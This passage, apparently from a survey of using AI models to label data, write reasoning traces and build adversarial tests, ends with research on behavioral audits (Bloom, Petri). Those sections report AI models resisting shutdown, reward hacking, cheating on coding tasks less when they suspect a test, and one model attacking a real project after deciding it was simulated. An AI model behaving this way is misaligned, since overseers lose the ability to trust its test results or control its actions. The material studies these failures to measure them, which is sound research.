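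An unclear criterion can have several readings, and the model that rewrites it has no information about which one the experts meant, so the judges may agree on the wrong one. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then asking people what those criteria should mean. This fits the earlier finding that judges do much better with human-written rubrics than with their own.

Judges also tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with two decision models, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The researchers expected the two kinds of judge to make different mistakes because they work so differently.

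Three language models judged the 84 cases in which one decision model, Jev, was most confident in a wrong answer. They gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), where independent errors would have produced about 50%. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, they gave the same wrong answer in 86.5% of verdicts, compared with an expected 48%.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions. In the datasets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on cases where the raters had disagreed. But the judges also made the same mistakes as each other on cases where the raters were unanimous.

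Combining judges therefore added little accuracy. The median score of a panel never clearly beat the best single judge. Another approach let a decision model handle the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to a language model. When the fallback was one of the cheaper language models, this gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. But on most of the datasets, such a combination matched the best language model for less than half the cost.

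### A labelling system at a bank

JPMorgan Chase uses several agents to sort messages by what customers are asking for. *MAFA*, by the bank's researchers Hegazy, Rodrigues and Naeem, reports that five annotators had been labelling about 3,000 messages a day while more than 30,000 arrived. A million unlabelled messages had built up in six months, and the annotators agreed with each other only 72% of the time.

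One agent first expands a short message, for example turning "cash back" into a list of related banking terms. Four others propose categories, two by reading the possible categories and two using a search for similar wording. A judge compares their proposals and chooses a category. On the bank's own test data, a single agent chose the right category 69.9% of the time, and the full system 83.7%. Without the judge, accuracy fell to 78.0%.

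The system rates its confidence in each label. It accepts about 85% of labels automatically, accepts another 10% but marks them for possible audit, and sends the remaining 5% to people. It cleared the backlog, and its labels matched human annotators' 86% of the time.

That figure is higher than the 72% agreement between annotators, but it also means that people disagree with 14% of the system's labels, and they review only 5%. Even if every label they reviewed were a disputed one, the system would still accept 9% of all labels despite a disagreement. Hegazy and colleagues do not report how accurate the labels are at each confidence level, which would show how serious this is. Their estimate of 5,187 hours saved per year assumes that people review 30% of the labels, not 5%.

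### Helping annotators instead of replacing them

A model can also assist a person who makes the final decision. *AIANO* (Khattab, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) tested an annotation tool of this kind with 15 people, including doctors, researchers and software developers. Participants answered questions from a collection of 60 short documents by highlighting relevant passages and then editing an answer the model drafted. Each person also did similar tasks in Label Studio, a widely used tool, with the order chosen at random.

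The median time fell from 10 minutes to 6 with the new tool. The share of relevant documents that people found rose from 78% to 88%, and the share of highlighted documents that were relevant rose from 87% to 89%.

Some of the improvement probably came from full-text search, which the new tool had and the Label Studio setup lacked. The model only drafted answers from passages that people had already highlighted, so search is a more likely reason than the model that they found more documents. The researchers did not assess the answers, so the study can't show whether people accepted mistakes in the drafts.

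*Potato 2.0* (Jurgens, Chen and Iyer, 2026) describes a tool that gradually hands labelling over to a model. One person refines the model's instructions and labels the cases where its confidence is lowest, while the model labels a growing share of the rest.

### Where replacement stalls

**Rare classes.** Suppose 1% of the 10,000 tax answers recommend something illegal. A model that flags none of them agrees with the experts 99% of the time, but its kappa is zero. A random gold set of 200 would contain about two illegal answers, which is too few to tell how many the model misses, and there is a 13% chance that it would contain none.

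Experts could instead label 100 of the answers that the model flagged and 100 of those it didn't. This works well for checking the flagged answers, but less well for estimating how many illegal answers the model missed. If the model flagged 300 answers, each of the 100 unflagged answers in the sample represents 97. Finding a single illegal one would suggest that the model had missed about 97, with a very wide margin of error. A reliable estimate of the number missed would take many more expert labels.

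Uneven labels can also distort comparisons between models. On the news summaries, Calderon and colleagues found that the model whose scores correlated least with people's was also the most likely to match or beat a random annotator on a given summary. They attribute this partly to uneven labels. When most summaries deserve similar scores, a model can often match people without telling good summaries from bad ones.

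**Contested judgments.** Researchers sometimes want to measure disagreement among raters. Omar and colleagues tested models on conversations that people of different ages, races, genders and education levels had rated for safety. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all the ratings. When they repeated the test within each of 13 groups, three failed among Latinx raters. Only Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, passed in every group.

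Here, a model that raises agreement may hide a real difference of opinion. The researchers therefore offer a stricter version of the test, in which a model also fails if it makes the labels too consistent. A model could pass this version without representing each group, so such projects still need enough raters from every group that matters.

Of the messages that JPMorgan Chase's system got wrong, 42% concerned something outside the bank's list of categories, 31% were too short to interpret and 27% contained several requests. If a customer types only "card", even a better model needs the rest of the conversation, or permission to leave the message unlabelled. To fix the other two problems, someone has to change the list of categories or allow more than one label per message.

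Annotators may also follow conventions that aren't in the rubric. On essays by people learning English, Rao and Callison-Burch found that 36% of human raters' scores were in the top two of five levels, compared with at most about 4% of the scores from Jev and each of the three language models. One possible explanation is that the raters had learned to overlook small mistakes that the rubric seemed to penalize. The Decider came close to the raters' own accuracy with the same rubric.

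Examples sometimes teach such conventions. When Calderon and colleagues added four labelled examples to the prompt for rating news summaries, the share of annotators that GPT-4o mini beat rose from zero to 77%. But in Omar and colleagues' later study, prompts with examples passed slightly less often overall than those without.

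## Generating reasoning traces

Reasoning traces show a model the steps for reaching an answer, which a label marking the answer as good does not include. In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest kind of training, a model learns to reproduce a trace and then the answer, so that it will work through new problems in a similar way. According to *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of this kind of training, having people write traces costs considerably more than having them write only the answers. Many researchers therefore have models write the traces.

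### Sampling solutions and filtering them

The standard procedure has five steps:

1. Collect problems whose answers a program can check.
2. Have a model solve each problem many times, with enough randomness that the solutions differ.
3. Discard solutions with a wrong final answer.
4. Remove near-duplicates and poor traces, such as ones that go in circles.
5. Fine-tune a model on what remains.

A model can also learn from reasoning traces it wrote itself. STaR, a method from 2022, trained a model on its own successful solutions.

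In one competition problem, a student chooses a program of four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin. The program must include English and at least one mathematics course, and the task is to count the possible programs. There are 10 ways to choose the other three courses, and only one (History, Art and Latin) has no mathematics, so the answer is 9. The filter keeps every solution whose final answer is 9.

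Filtering also makes the data easier, because the problems a model most needs to learn from are the most likely to drop out. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. A Gemma 2 model with 27 billion parameters produced a trace with the right answer for 5,809 problems, compared with 1,295 for the 2-billion-parameter version.

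Traces that pass the filter can still contain a lot of unnecessary text. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) removed about 20% of the text in a set of long traces, all from the middle, where models often recheck their work or backtrack. Three models trained on the shortened traces scored 1.1 to 1.7 points higher on average than the same models trained on the full traces. Keeping only the beginning or only the end usually lowered scores. The gains are small, but they suggest that a training trace doesn't have to include all of the reasoning.

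### Writing a rationale for a known answer

If every sampled solution fails, a model can receive the correct answer and write steps that lead to it. STaR did this for problems that its model got wrong.

In *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri (2025) used this variant to produce more than 500,000 traces in English, Italian and Spanish. They gave Qwen3-32B a medical exam question, its options, the correct answer and related Wikipedia passages, and told it to explore several possibilities before reaching a conclusion. They discarded traces that ended in the wrong option, which made up less than 5% of the total. Because the model already knew the answer, passing this check is weak evidence of good reasoning.

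The traces were still useful for training. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 51.6% on three sets of medical questions after training on questions and answers alone. It averaged 54.3% when the training data also included traces written without Wikipedia, and 56.7% when the traces were based on Wikipedia.

A second model can check generated rationales against their sources. For questions about medical images, *OpenMedReason* (2026) has one model draft a rationale from the correct answer, the image and the source article. GPT-5 mini then removes claims that this material does not support.

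### Labelling each step

A final answer cannot show where a solution went wrong. For PRM800K, a dataset released in 2023, people labelled individual steps in model-written solutions to mathematics problems. Researchers used the labels to train judges that grade each step.

Math-Shepherd, a later method, replaced the human labels with more sampling. A model completes the solution many times from each step, and the step's score is the share of completions that reach the correct answer. The table shows an invented example for the course problem, with eight completions per step.

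| Step in the trace | Completions that reach 9 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. English takes one place, so the student chooses three courses from the other five. | 7 of 8 | 0.88 |
| 2. There are 10 ways to do this. | 7 of 8 | 0.88 |
| 3. Three of them contain no mathematics. | 1 of 8 | 0.13 |
| 4. 10 − 3 = 7. | 0 of 8 | 0 |

The drop at step 3 shows where the mistake is. One completion still reached 9 because it listed the combinations, which showed that only one had no mathematics. A looser rule that accepted any step with at least one successful completion would have labelled step 3 correct.

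Labelling these four steps takes 32 extra completions, and the scores are still rough. If a model succeeds from a step half the time, eight completions give a margin of error of about 35 percentage points. The score also depends on the model's ability to finish the solution, so a sound but unusual step may score badly because the model can't continue from it.

### When wrong answers make better training data

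Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether developers are right to discard traces with wrong answers. They compared correct solutions written by people, model-written traces with the right final answer, and model-written traces with the wrong one.

They used each kind to fine-tune small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on four tasks: MATH, GSM8K (school word problems), MBPP (short Python exercises) and Countdown, in which the solver must combine given numbers to reach a target. Countdown has no human solutions. The table shows each model's best accuracy on test problems. In the table, the model-written traces come from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

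| Task | Model trained | Human traces | Model traces, wrong answer | Model traces, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma 2B | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MATH | Gemma 9B | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| MATH | Llama 8B | 19% | 23% | 22% |
| MATH | Qwen 1.5B | 56% | 53% | 52% |
| GSM8K | Gemma 2B | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| GSM8K | Llama 8B | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| GSM8K | Qwen 1.5B | 70% | 69% | 70% |
| MBPP | Gemma 2B | 22% | 26% | 29% |
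| MBPP | Llama 8B | 40% | 43% | 49% |
| MBPP | Qwen 1.5B | 28% | 45% | 47% |
| Countdown | Gemma 2B | – | 16% | 36% |
| Countdown | Llama 8B | – | 21% | 38% |
| Countdown | Qwen 1.5B | – | 18% | 34% |

Training on traces with wrong answers beat training on correct human traces in eight of the ten comparisons. Both exceptions involve Qwen on mathematics, where it scored 53% and 69% before training. Traces with right answers usually worked even better, especially on Countdown.

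On GSM8K, the wrong-answer traces slightly outperformed the right-answer traces for two models. The wrong-answer traces could only come from problems that the large Gemma model sometimes failed, so they may have covered harder material.

These are best scores, and the averages are less favorable for Llama on MATH, at 15% with wrong-answer traces and 17% with human ones. For Gemma 2B, however, the researchers ran the MATH experiment five times, and the three kinds of trace averaged 16.2%, 18.3% and 22.3%, with little variation between runs.

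The researchers propose two explanations. One is that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own writing. To test this, they had the large Gemma paraphrase the human solutions without changing the logic. On MATH, the paraphrases raised accuracy from 17% to 20% for Gemma 2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma 9B. On MBPP, the three models gained between 5 and 18 points.

This supports the explanation, but some of the gain could come from learning the expected answer format from the paraphrases. In the example the researchers print, the paraphrase ends with the standard final-answer line specified in the test prompt, and the human solution does not.

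The other explanation is that a trace with a wrong answer can consist mostly of good steps. One trace for the course problem split it into the right three cases, but ended with 15 because it twice counted six ways to choose two courses from three, when there are only three ways. The researchers inspected 20 wrong-answer traces and found only minor problems in 13.

They also had the large Gemma write solutions that were wrong throughout. One multiplied the ratio of lemons to gallons of lemonade by the square root of the number of lemons. When a quarter of the training traces were wrong in this way and the rest had right answers, Gemma 2B's accuracy on MATH fell from 23% to 18%. It fell to 14% when half were wrong and to 8% when all were, so a familiar style did not make up for bad reasoning.

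The experiments used models of at most 9 billion parameters, so they do not show whether larger models would benefit in the same way.

### When another model's style gets in the way

In *WEASEL*, Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in agents that use websites. Each recorded step in their training data included an action and reasoning written by another model. They kept the actions but had Qwen3-8B write its own reasoning for each one, then trained it on the result.

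Before training, Qwen completed 16.4% of the 165 web tasks in WebArena-Lite. Training on 10,000 randomly chosen steps with the other model's reasoning left its score at 16.5%, while using its own reasoning raised it to 18.2%. When the researchers chose the steps more carefully, the scores were 17.0% with the other model's reasoning and 21.2% with Qwen's own, a difference of only about seven tasks.

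Training with the other model's reasoning sometimes made Qwen worse. In one run with all 52,000 steps, its success on simple workplace tasks fell from 35.2% to 15.5%, but that run also used shortened web pages. With full pages, the score fell only to 33.3%, so the reasoning style was probably not the main cause.

### Reconstructing reasoning that a model does not show

Some leading AI developers hide their models' reasoning and return only an answer or a short summary. Wang (2026), in *TraceForge*, describes a way to write a substitute:

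1. A generator, itself a Qwen model, studies 10,000 conversations from Qwen3.8-Max and learns to restore the reasoning from the rest of the conversation, including the answer.
2. A critic learns to tell the real traces from the generated ones, and the two models train against each other for five rounds.
3. The generator receives an answer from another model, the teacher, and writes several traces that lead to it. The critic picks the most realistic one.

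Wang tested the traces by training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 examples of coding work. The table shows its scores on two programming benchmarks. TraceInversion is an earlier method of reconstructing reasoning.

| Source of the traces | Source of the answers | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 64.6% | 52.4% |
| TraceForge | Claude Fable 5 | 68.3% | 59.5% |
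| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 47.0% | 24.6% |
| TraceInversion | GPT-6.1 | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| TraceForge | GPT-6.1 | 59.2% | 60.1% |

With the same questions and answers, TraceForge's traces led to better scores than Fable's own. Wang suspects that the student finds its own model family's style easier to learn. But each result comes from a single training run, and the HumanEval+ scores were unstable. At one earlier checkpoint, the model trained on Fable's traces was ahead by 10 points. It later dropped to 33.5% before recovering. TraceForge's lead on MBPP+ is more convincing because it appeared at all five checkpoints Wang measured.

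Style can't be the only factor. Qwen3.8-Max's traces were also in the family's style and did much worse, though they came with different answers.

It is less clear what a reconstructed trace is evidence of. GPT-6.1 estimated how likely each trace was to be genuine, not whether its reasoning was correct. Real traces averaged 0.66, TraceForge's averaged 0.68, and the imitations the critic selected averaged 0.82. Since the selected imitations scored higher than the real traces, GPT-6.1 was probably responding to how typical a trace looked.

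A reconstructed trace shows only that the generator could write plausible reasoning that leads to the answer. It does not show how Fable reached the answer, and Wang does not claim that it does. It also is not evidence that the answer is right. Given Astra's answer to Anna's tax question, the generator would probably write sensible-looking reasoning that never mentions the August 2027 deadline. A model trained on that trace could learn to miss the deadline too.

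### Teaching a model when to refuse

Traces can also teach a model to decide whether it has enough evidence to answer. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained four models to answer questions from documents that may conflict or be irrelevant. In each trace, the model judges every document, describes how the documents relate, and then either answers or refuses.

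The researchers measured refusals with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a model refuses unnecessarily or answers without enough evidence. Before training, the models scored at most 0.429 with any of three prompts. After training on 862 main examples and a few dozen extra ones, they all scored at least 0.826.

Two models were also trained on the main examples without the traces. With a short prompt, they did worse on every measure, with the largest difference in how many of their refusals were justified. However, the traces contain a verdict on each document that the answers alone do not, so the benefit may come from this extra information rather than from writing out the reasoning in order.

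A committee of models produced the document verdicts. On a sample of 100, the verdicts matched the majority of three human reviewers 92% of the time.

### What a correct answer leaves unchecked

A trace can reach the right answer by luck. In one solution to the course problem, the large Gemma correctly found three programs with both Algebra and Geometry. It then counted the same three programs twice more under other descriptions and added 3 + 3 + 3 to get 9. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues inspected 20 traces with right answers and found seriously flawed reasoning in six.

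Scoring each step by completing the solution might not catch this error. Once the trace has counted the programs three times, most completions would add the numbers and reach 9, so the false steps would get high scores.

In medicine, many intermediate steps have no agreed result to check. Clinical notes usually record what doctors concluded but not how they reasoned. *MERLIN-DDx* (Frick, Fast and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap with reasoning traces for 10,400 real hospital admissions. Models listed the symptoms, ranked possible diagnoses, revised the ranking after seeing lab results, and predicted the diagnosis codes that the hospital recorded at discharge.

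Each stage had its own check. The symptoms had to resemble an online medical encyclopedia's list for the confirmed disease. The confirmed diagnosis had to rank first or second before the lab results and first afterwards. The system sampled 30 candidates at a time and kept the best. If none passed, it sampled again, for up to four rounds.

Models trained on the traces scored 1.7 to 6.9 points higher than models trained on the same cases without them, on a measure that gives rare and common diagnoses equal weight. But clinicians who audited the rationales found that the checking and resampling had not improved them. The checks select for conclusions that match a reference, and a model can reach those without giving better reasons. The symptom check could also penalize an accurate description of a patient whose illness differs from the textbook description.

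The final stage also shows how a justification can fail to support its answer. When a model's list of codes passed but was not perfect, the researchers replaced it with the hospital's list. This changed more than 99% of the accepted traces at that stage and turned 34% to 40% of the reasons for individual codes into placeholders.

A judge can also read each step. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) prompts the judge to accept a clinical step if it is appropriate, supported by the case and logically consistent. This works only if the judge can identify which steps are appropriate.

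Automatic detectors also raise many false alarms. In *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to recognize factual errors from a model's internal activity. On one model's answers to medical exam questions, the detector caught 86% of the faulty steps, but only half of the steps it flagged were faulty.

### What experts add

Experts can write solutions to problems that no sampled trace solves, and they can check the answers that the filter depends on. Clinicians agreed with the reference diagnosis in only 77% of the cases they reviewed for Frick and colleagues, so the filter may have kept some traces because they matched a doubtful diagnosis.

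Disputed steps need more than one expert. In the physics study described earlier, physicists' labels for where a solution first went wrong often differed from those produced by a debate between models. *Colon-X* (2025), a project on reading colonoscopy images, avoided human-written traces partly because they vary from one observer to another. Instead, two agents wrote and revised the traces. Clinicians rated 96.83% of them clinically correct, but the agents had the correct answers when they wrote them.

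Eleven doctors reviewed 75 traces for Ferrazzi and colleagues. They found that the main weakness was medical knowledge rather than logic. For example, some traces emphasized one detail and neglected the rest of the patient's history, or misapplied a standard diagnostic procedure. Only one doctor read each trace, so the review cannot measure how often doctors would disagree.

Expert-written traces can also capture knowledge that rarely appears in text, such as how often home sales run late, but they are scarce. Frick and colleagues cite an earlier dataset of physician-annotated reasoning that covers only 511 admission notes.

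Such traces can be more useful when a model paraphrases them. On MATH, Gemma 9B did better with the paraphrased human solutions than with any of the other traces.

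## Creating adversarial tests

Agents write adversarial tests to expose failures. They make three main kinds, which differ in how anyone can tell that a failure has occurred.

| Kind of test | What the agent writes | What the test exposes | How the result is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | A damaged version of sound material | A model that overlooks the error | The agent recorded where it put the error |
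| Program test | Inputs for a program | A program that gives wrong outputs or runs too slowly | A correct program provides the right outputs |
| Behavioral scenario | A situation with a simulated user and often simulated tools | A model that misbehaves under pressure or temptation | A judge applies a definition of the behavior |

### Planting errors in scientific papers

Researchers would like models to help reviewers find errors in scientific papers. To test models on this, they need papers with known errors, but retraction notes often don't say exactly what was wrong, and paying experts to find out is expensive. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, therefore had GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro plant errors in 623 peer-reviewed machine-learning papers. Each model worked through four steps:

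1. It listed the paper's main claims.
2. For each claim, it rewrote one or more passages so that the claim no longer held, and explained the error.
3. A fresh copy of the model rejected changes that announced themselves as errors or only pointed out a limitation the paper already had. It also rejected errors that it considered too easy.
4. Another copy read the altered paper, knowing that it contained an error, and tried to find it. The researchers discarded any error that it found.

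Suppose the spam-filter paper from earlier claims that old scams return because the filter trains only on the past month's user reports. A model could change the methods section to say that messages in the junk folder also count as reports. The filter would then keep training on the scams it blocks, so the paper's explanation would fail, although every sentence would still read normally. An error based on a paper's own claims is more likely to matter to that paper than one taken from a standard list of error types.

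Only 5% of GPT 5's 9,154 errors survived, compared with 32% of Gemini's 4,025. Most of the difference comes from step 3, where GPT 5 rejected about four-fifths of its own errors as too easy and Gemini rejected about one-sixth. The researchers kept one error per paper from each model's surviving set, which gave them 713 altered papers.

People checked only a sample of the planted errors, and judged 53 of 59 from Gemini (90%) and 57 of 59 from GPT 5 (97%) to be valid. The other eight restated an assumption or pointed out an existing limitation. If the sample is typical, about 55 of the 713 papers contain no valid planted error.

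Five models then read the papers and named up to 10 suspicious passages in each. GPT 5 found 39% of the errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 20%. When only the top-ranked passage counted, no model found more than 9%. All five models date from 2025, so newer ones would probably do better.

GPT 5 also found 31% of its own errors, even though its filter was meant to remove the ones it could find. The filter ran only once and used a stricter rule for deciding whether a passage matched. A model may therefore be able to find an error that it missed on one attempt.

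A model gets no credit for finding a genuine mistake that was already in the paper. Planted errors may also differ from the mistakes that scientists make, so a good score here doesn't guarantee that a model would be a good reviewer.

### Testing programs

A wrong program can pass a weak set of tests. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) gives an example from a programming contest. The task is to multiply every pair of numbers in a list of up to 200,000 and add up the products. For the list 2, 3, 4, the answer is 6 + 8 + 12 = 26.

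A program that multiplies the pairs one at a time needs about 20 billion multiplications for the longest list, which is too slow. A fast program squares the total, subtracts the square of each number and halves the result. For the same short list, this gives (81 − 29) ÷ 2 = 26. A Qwen model wrote a slow program that failed the contest's official tests but passed two sets of synthetic tests, because the lists in the synthetic tests were short. Longer lists, generated by a few lines of code, showed that the program was too slow.

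Tests can also reject a correct program. If a task allows at most 200,000 numbers and a test contains 200,001, a correct program that reserved space for only 200,000 might crash.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCode*, tried to reduce both kinds of mistake. Their system has a model write three candidate validators, which are programs that reject inputs outside the task's limits. It tests each one on 40 inputs, 30 of which are only slightly invalid, and keeps the most accurate. It then generates small inputs that cover every simple case, large and extreme inputs, and inputs that make inefficient programs run slowly. Some tasks have several right answers, so the system finally chooses a program to check the outputs, much as it chose the validator.

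The researchers compared the resulting verdicts with official contest verdicts on about 196,000 programs written by people, half of them right.

| Test set | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% |
| HardTests | 12.1% | 25.8% |
| AutoCode | 3.7% | 14.1% |

AutoCode made far fewer mistakes but still rejected one right program in seven. Accepting even a small share of the wrong programs can also do a lot of harm in training, because most attempts at a hard problem are wrong. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, 100 of them right. At AutoCode's rates, the tests would accept 86 right programs and 33 wrong ones, so 28% of the accepted programs would be wrong. At HardTests' rates, they would accept 74 right programs and 109 wrong ones, so nearly 60% would be wrong.

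On 720 more recent problems, AutoCode accepted only 1.3% of wrong programs and rejected 1.2% of right ones. But GPT-5 wrote these tests, while the older o3 model wrote the first set. The programs being tested also came from models instead of people. It is unclear which of these changes explains the difference in results, and the researchers could not run the older methods on the new problems.

In some contest tasks, a program must send queries and use the replies, for example to find a hidden number from the replies "higher" and "lower." To choose a test for these tasks, AutoCode plants errors in a correct program by making small changes, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to." It then picks the test that accepts the original and rejects the largest number of altered versions. RubricArmor, described earlier, strengthens rubrics in a similar way.

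### How Bloom measures a behavior

Unlike a contest, which has official verdicts, there is no answer key for how often a model flatters users or resists being shut down. In December 2025 Anthropic released Bloom, a tool that turns a description of such a behavior into a set of tests. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four stages. The example in the table is invented and builds on the adversarial variant of Anna's tax question.

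| Stage | What the agent does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Reads the researcher's description and any sample transcripts, then explains in more detail how the behavior arises and why it matters | The behavior is giving up correct advice because the user cites someone who sounds knowledgeable. |
| Ideation | Writes scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user, and the instructions and tools that the target model will get | Anna's realtor has told her that she has until August 2029 to sell. In another scenario, a tenant trusts a neighbor's account of the law on deposits. |
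| Rollout | Plays the user, invents any tool results and adapts to what the target model says | The target model corrects the date. Anna replies that her realtor has 20 years of experience. |
| Judgment | Scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appears, after which another model summarizes the whole set | The target model accepts the wrong date and apologizes. The score is 9. |

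The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7. Bloom writes new scenarios on every run, so Gupta and colleagues advise researchers to publish the configuration file, called the seed, with any result.

The researchers used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviors, which took only a few days. For one of these, delusional sycophancy, in which a model encourages a user's delusions, Anthropic reports rates of 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, and its own Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios and judged the answers. But Opus 4.1 also found self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown, in 85% of its own transcripts, so it did not simply favor Claude models.

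To check whether Bloom detects real differences, Gupta and colleagues gave Claude models instructions, hidden from the judge, to show ten unusual behaviors, such as defending the moral worth of objects. They compared each altered model with an unaltered version, using 50 conversations for each. Bloom distinguished the two for nine of the ten behaviors. The exception was self-promotion, which the unaltered model showed about as often.

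This was a fairly easy test. The researchers gave the altered models the same description of the behavior that they gave Bloom, so the scenarios were bound to match the behavior well. A model that picked up a habit in training might show it less often, or in situations the description doesn't mention.

The researchers also scored 40 transcripts by hand. Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, compared with 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.47 for GPT-5. The Claude models had an advantage because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions based on those models' mistakes. The researchers also built the tool, so outside raters might agree less with its scores.

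### The choice of model affects the results

Gupta and colleagues asked several models to write 100 scenarios each for measuring political bias. The models covered a similar range of topics, but their questions differed in type and political slant. Claude and Grok mostly wrote opinion questions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly wrote policy questions. Grok's questions leaned towards the Democrats much more often than the other models' did, Kimi's leaned conservative more often, and GPT-5's were almost all neutral. A target model could therefore look more or less biased depending on which model wrote the questions.

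The choice of model to play the user can also affect the results. In one test, a model had been altered to become more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The average scores of the altered and unaltered models were only about one point apart when GPT-5 played the user, but about six points apart when the other models did. A researcher who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the behavior was almost absent.

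Changing the settings can also change how the tested models rank. Gupta and colleagues measured how often four Claude models favored their own work when they had to pick the best of several options. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased under nearly every setting, but the order of the other three changed considerably depending on how much reasoning Bloom's own models did.

### How Petri differs

Bloom requires a researcher to know which behavior to measure. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released shortly before Bloom, helps researchers find behaviors they may not have expected. An auditor agent receives a short instruction about a situation and starts a conversation with the target model. If one approach isn't working, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try another. A judge scores the transcript for many kinds of misbehavior, and researchers read the most worrying examples.

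Petri's auditor actively searches for failures, so the share of transcripts that contain one doesn't show how often the failure would occur in normal use. Bloom never goes back to an earlier point in a conversation and tests one behavior in many situations, so its rates are easier to compare. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behavior and then Bloom to measure how common it is.

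*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) shows that Petri's scores can drop sharply when the auditor receives a real codebase as inspiration. The study tested coding agents for reward hacking, in this case using unintended workarounds on impossible tasks. With the codebase, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 out of 10 for one pairing of auditor and target model, and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. The other two pairings scored near the minimum either way.

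Giving the auditor transcripts of the target model from a related benchmark had the opposite effect, raising scores in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of the increase remained when the auditor received only the benchmark's abstract, probably because the abstract suggested how to set up a suitable task. The target models were the same throughout, so the differences came from the auditors' scenarios. The researchers found no consistent effect on the two other behaviors they tested.

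### Why realism is the main obstacle

A behavioral test is useful only if the model acts as it would in real use. The auditor has to invent the user's messages, the files and the output of every command, and keep them consistent over dozens of turns. It might make a mistake such as listing 12 files in a folder at the start and nine later, with nothing to explain the change. Invented details can also look wrong without contradicting anything. In one test described below, the model Kimi K3 wrote that a made-up identifier looked like a "fake mocked value."

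Recent models often identify a situation as a possible test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier audits in which some models output text saying this in 17% to 21% of cases.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without saying so, and voicing a suspicion doesn't necessarily change what it does. To check more directly whether suspicion affects behavior, Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model during automated audits. In 43% of them, it found signs that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic did not say whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

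A small experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a coding task in 34% of attempts. When the prompt also said the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The results come from a single environment, and the author calls them very tentative.

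Models also mistake real situations for simulations. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found in replications that the model often convinced itself, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. Good behavior is harder to interpret, since the model may be behaving well only because it suspects a test.

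### Making scenarios more realistic

**Human screening.** In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) assembled 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors. Some came from Bloom's first two stages, some from Petri and some from people. Reviewers screened every machine-generated scenario for realism, difficulty and fit with the behavior. Paid participants with AI experience then rated 100 scenarios on a scale of 1 to 5.

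Petrova and Burden report an average of 4.10 for what they call overall realism, but this includes ratings for clarity, relevance and fit. The two ratings closest to realism were the lowest, at 3.86 for plausibility and 3.91 for naturalness. Petrova and Burden attribute the plausibility score partly to deliberately extreme scenarios. They did not report ratings for the scenarios that reviewers rejected, so the study doesn't show how much screening helped. A scenario that seems natural to a person could still look like a test to a model.

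**Real session transcripts.** In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) started from public records of real coding sessions, so their auditor didn't have to invent a whole project. They cut each session at a suitable point and had the auditor continue it for up to three exchanges, steering it towards a situation that might tempt the target model to exceed its instructions.

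A judge then compared each transcript with real sessions and chose the more realistic one. The continued sessions won 42% of the comparisons, almost the same as the original sessions (43%). Scenarios that Petri invented from scratch won 29%. The target models voiced uncertain suspicion of a test in 5 of the 900 continued sessions and never said outright that they were being tested.

Some of this realism comes from the genuine first part of each session, which the judge also saw. The comparison used only 10 original sessions. An auditor would have more chances to contradict itself in a longer continuation. The method also needs records of real use, which are harder to obtain for tax advice or medicine than for public coding projects.

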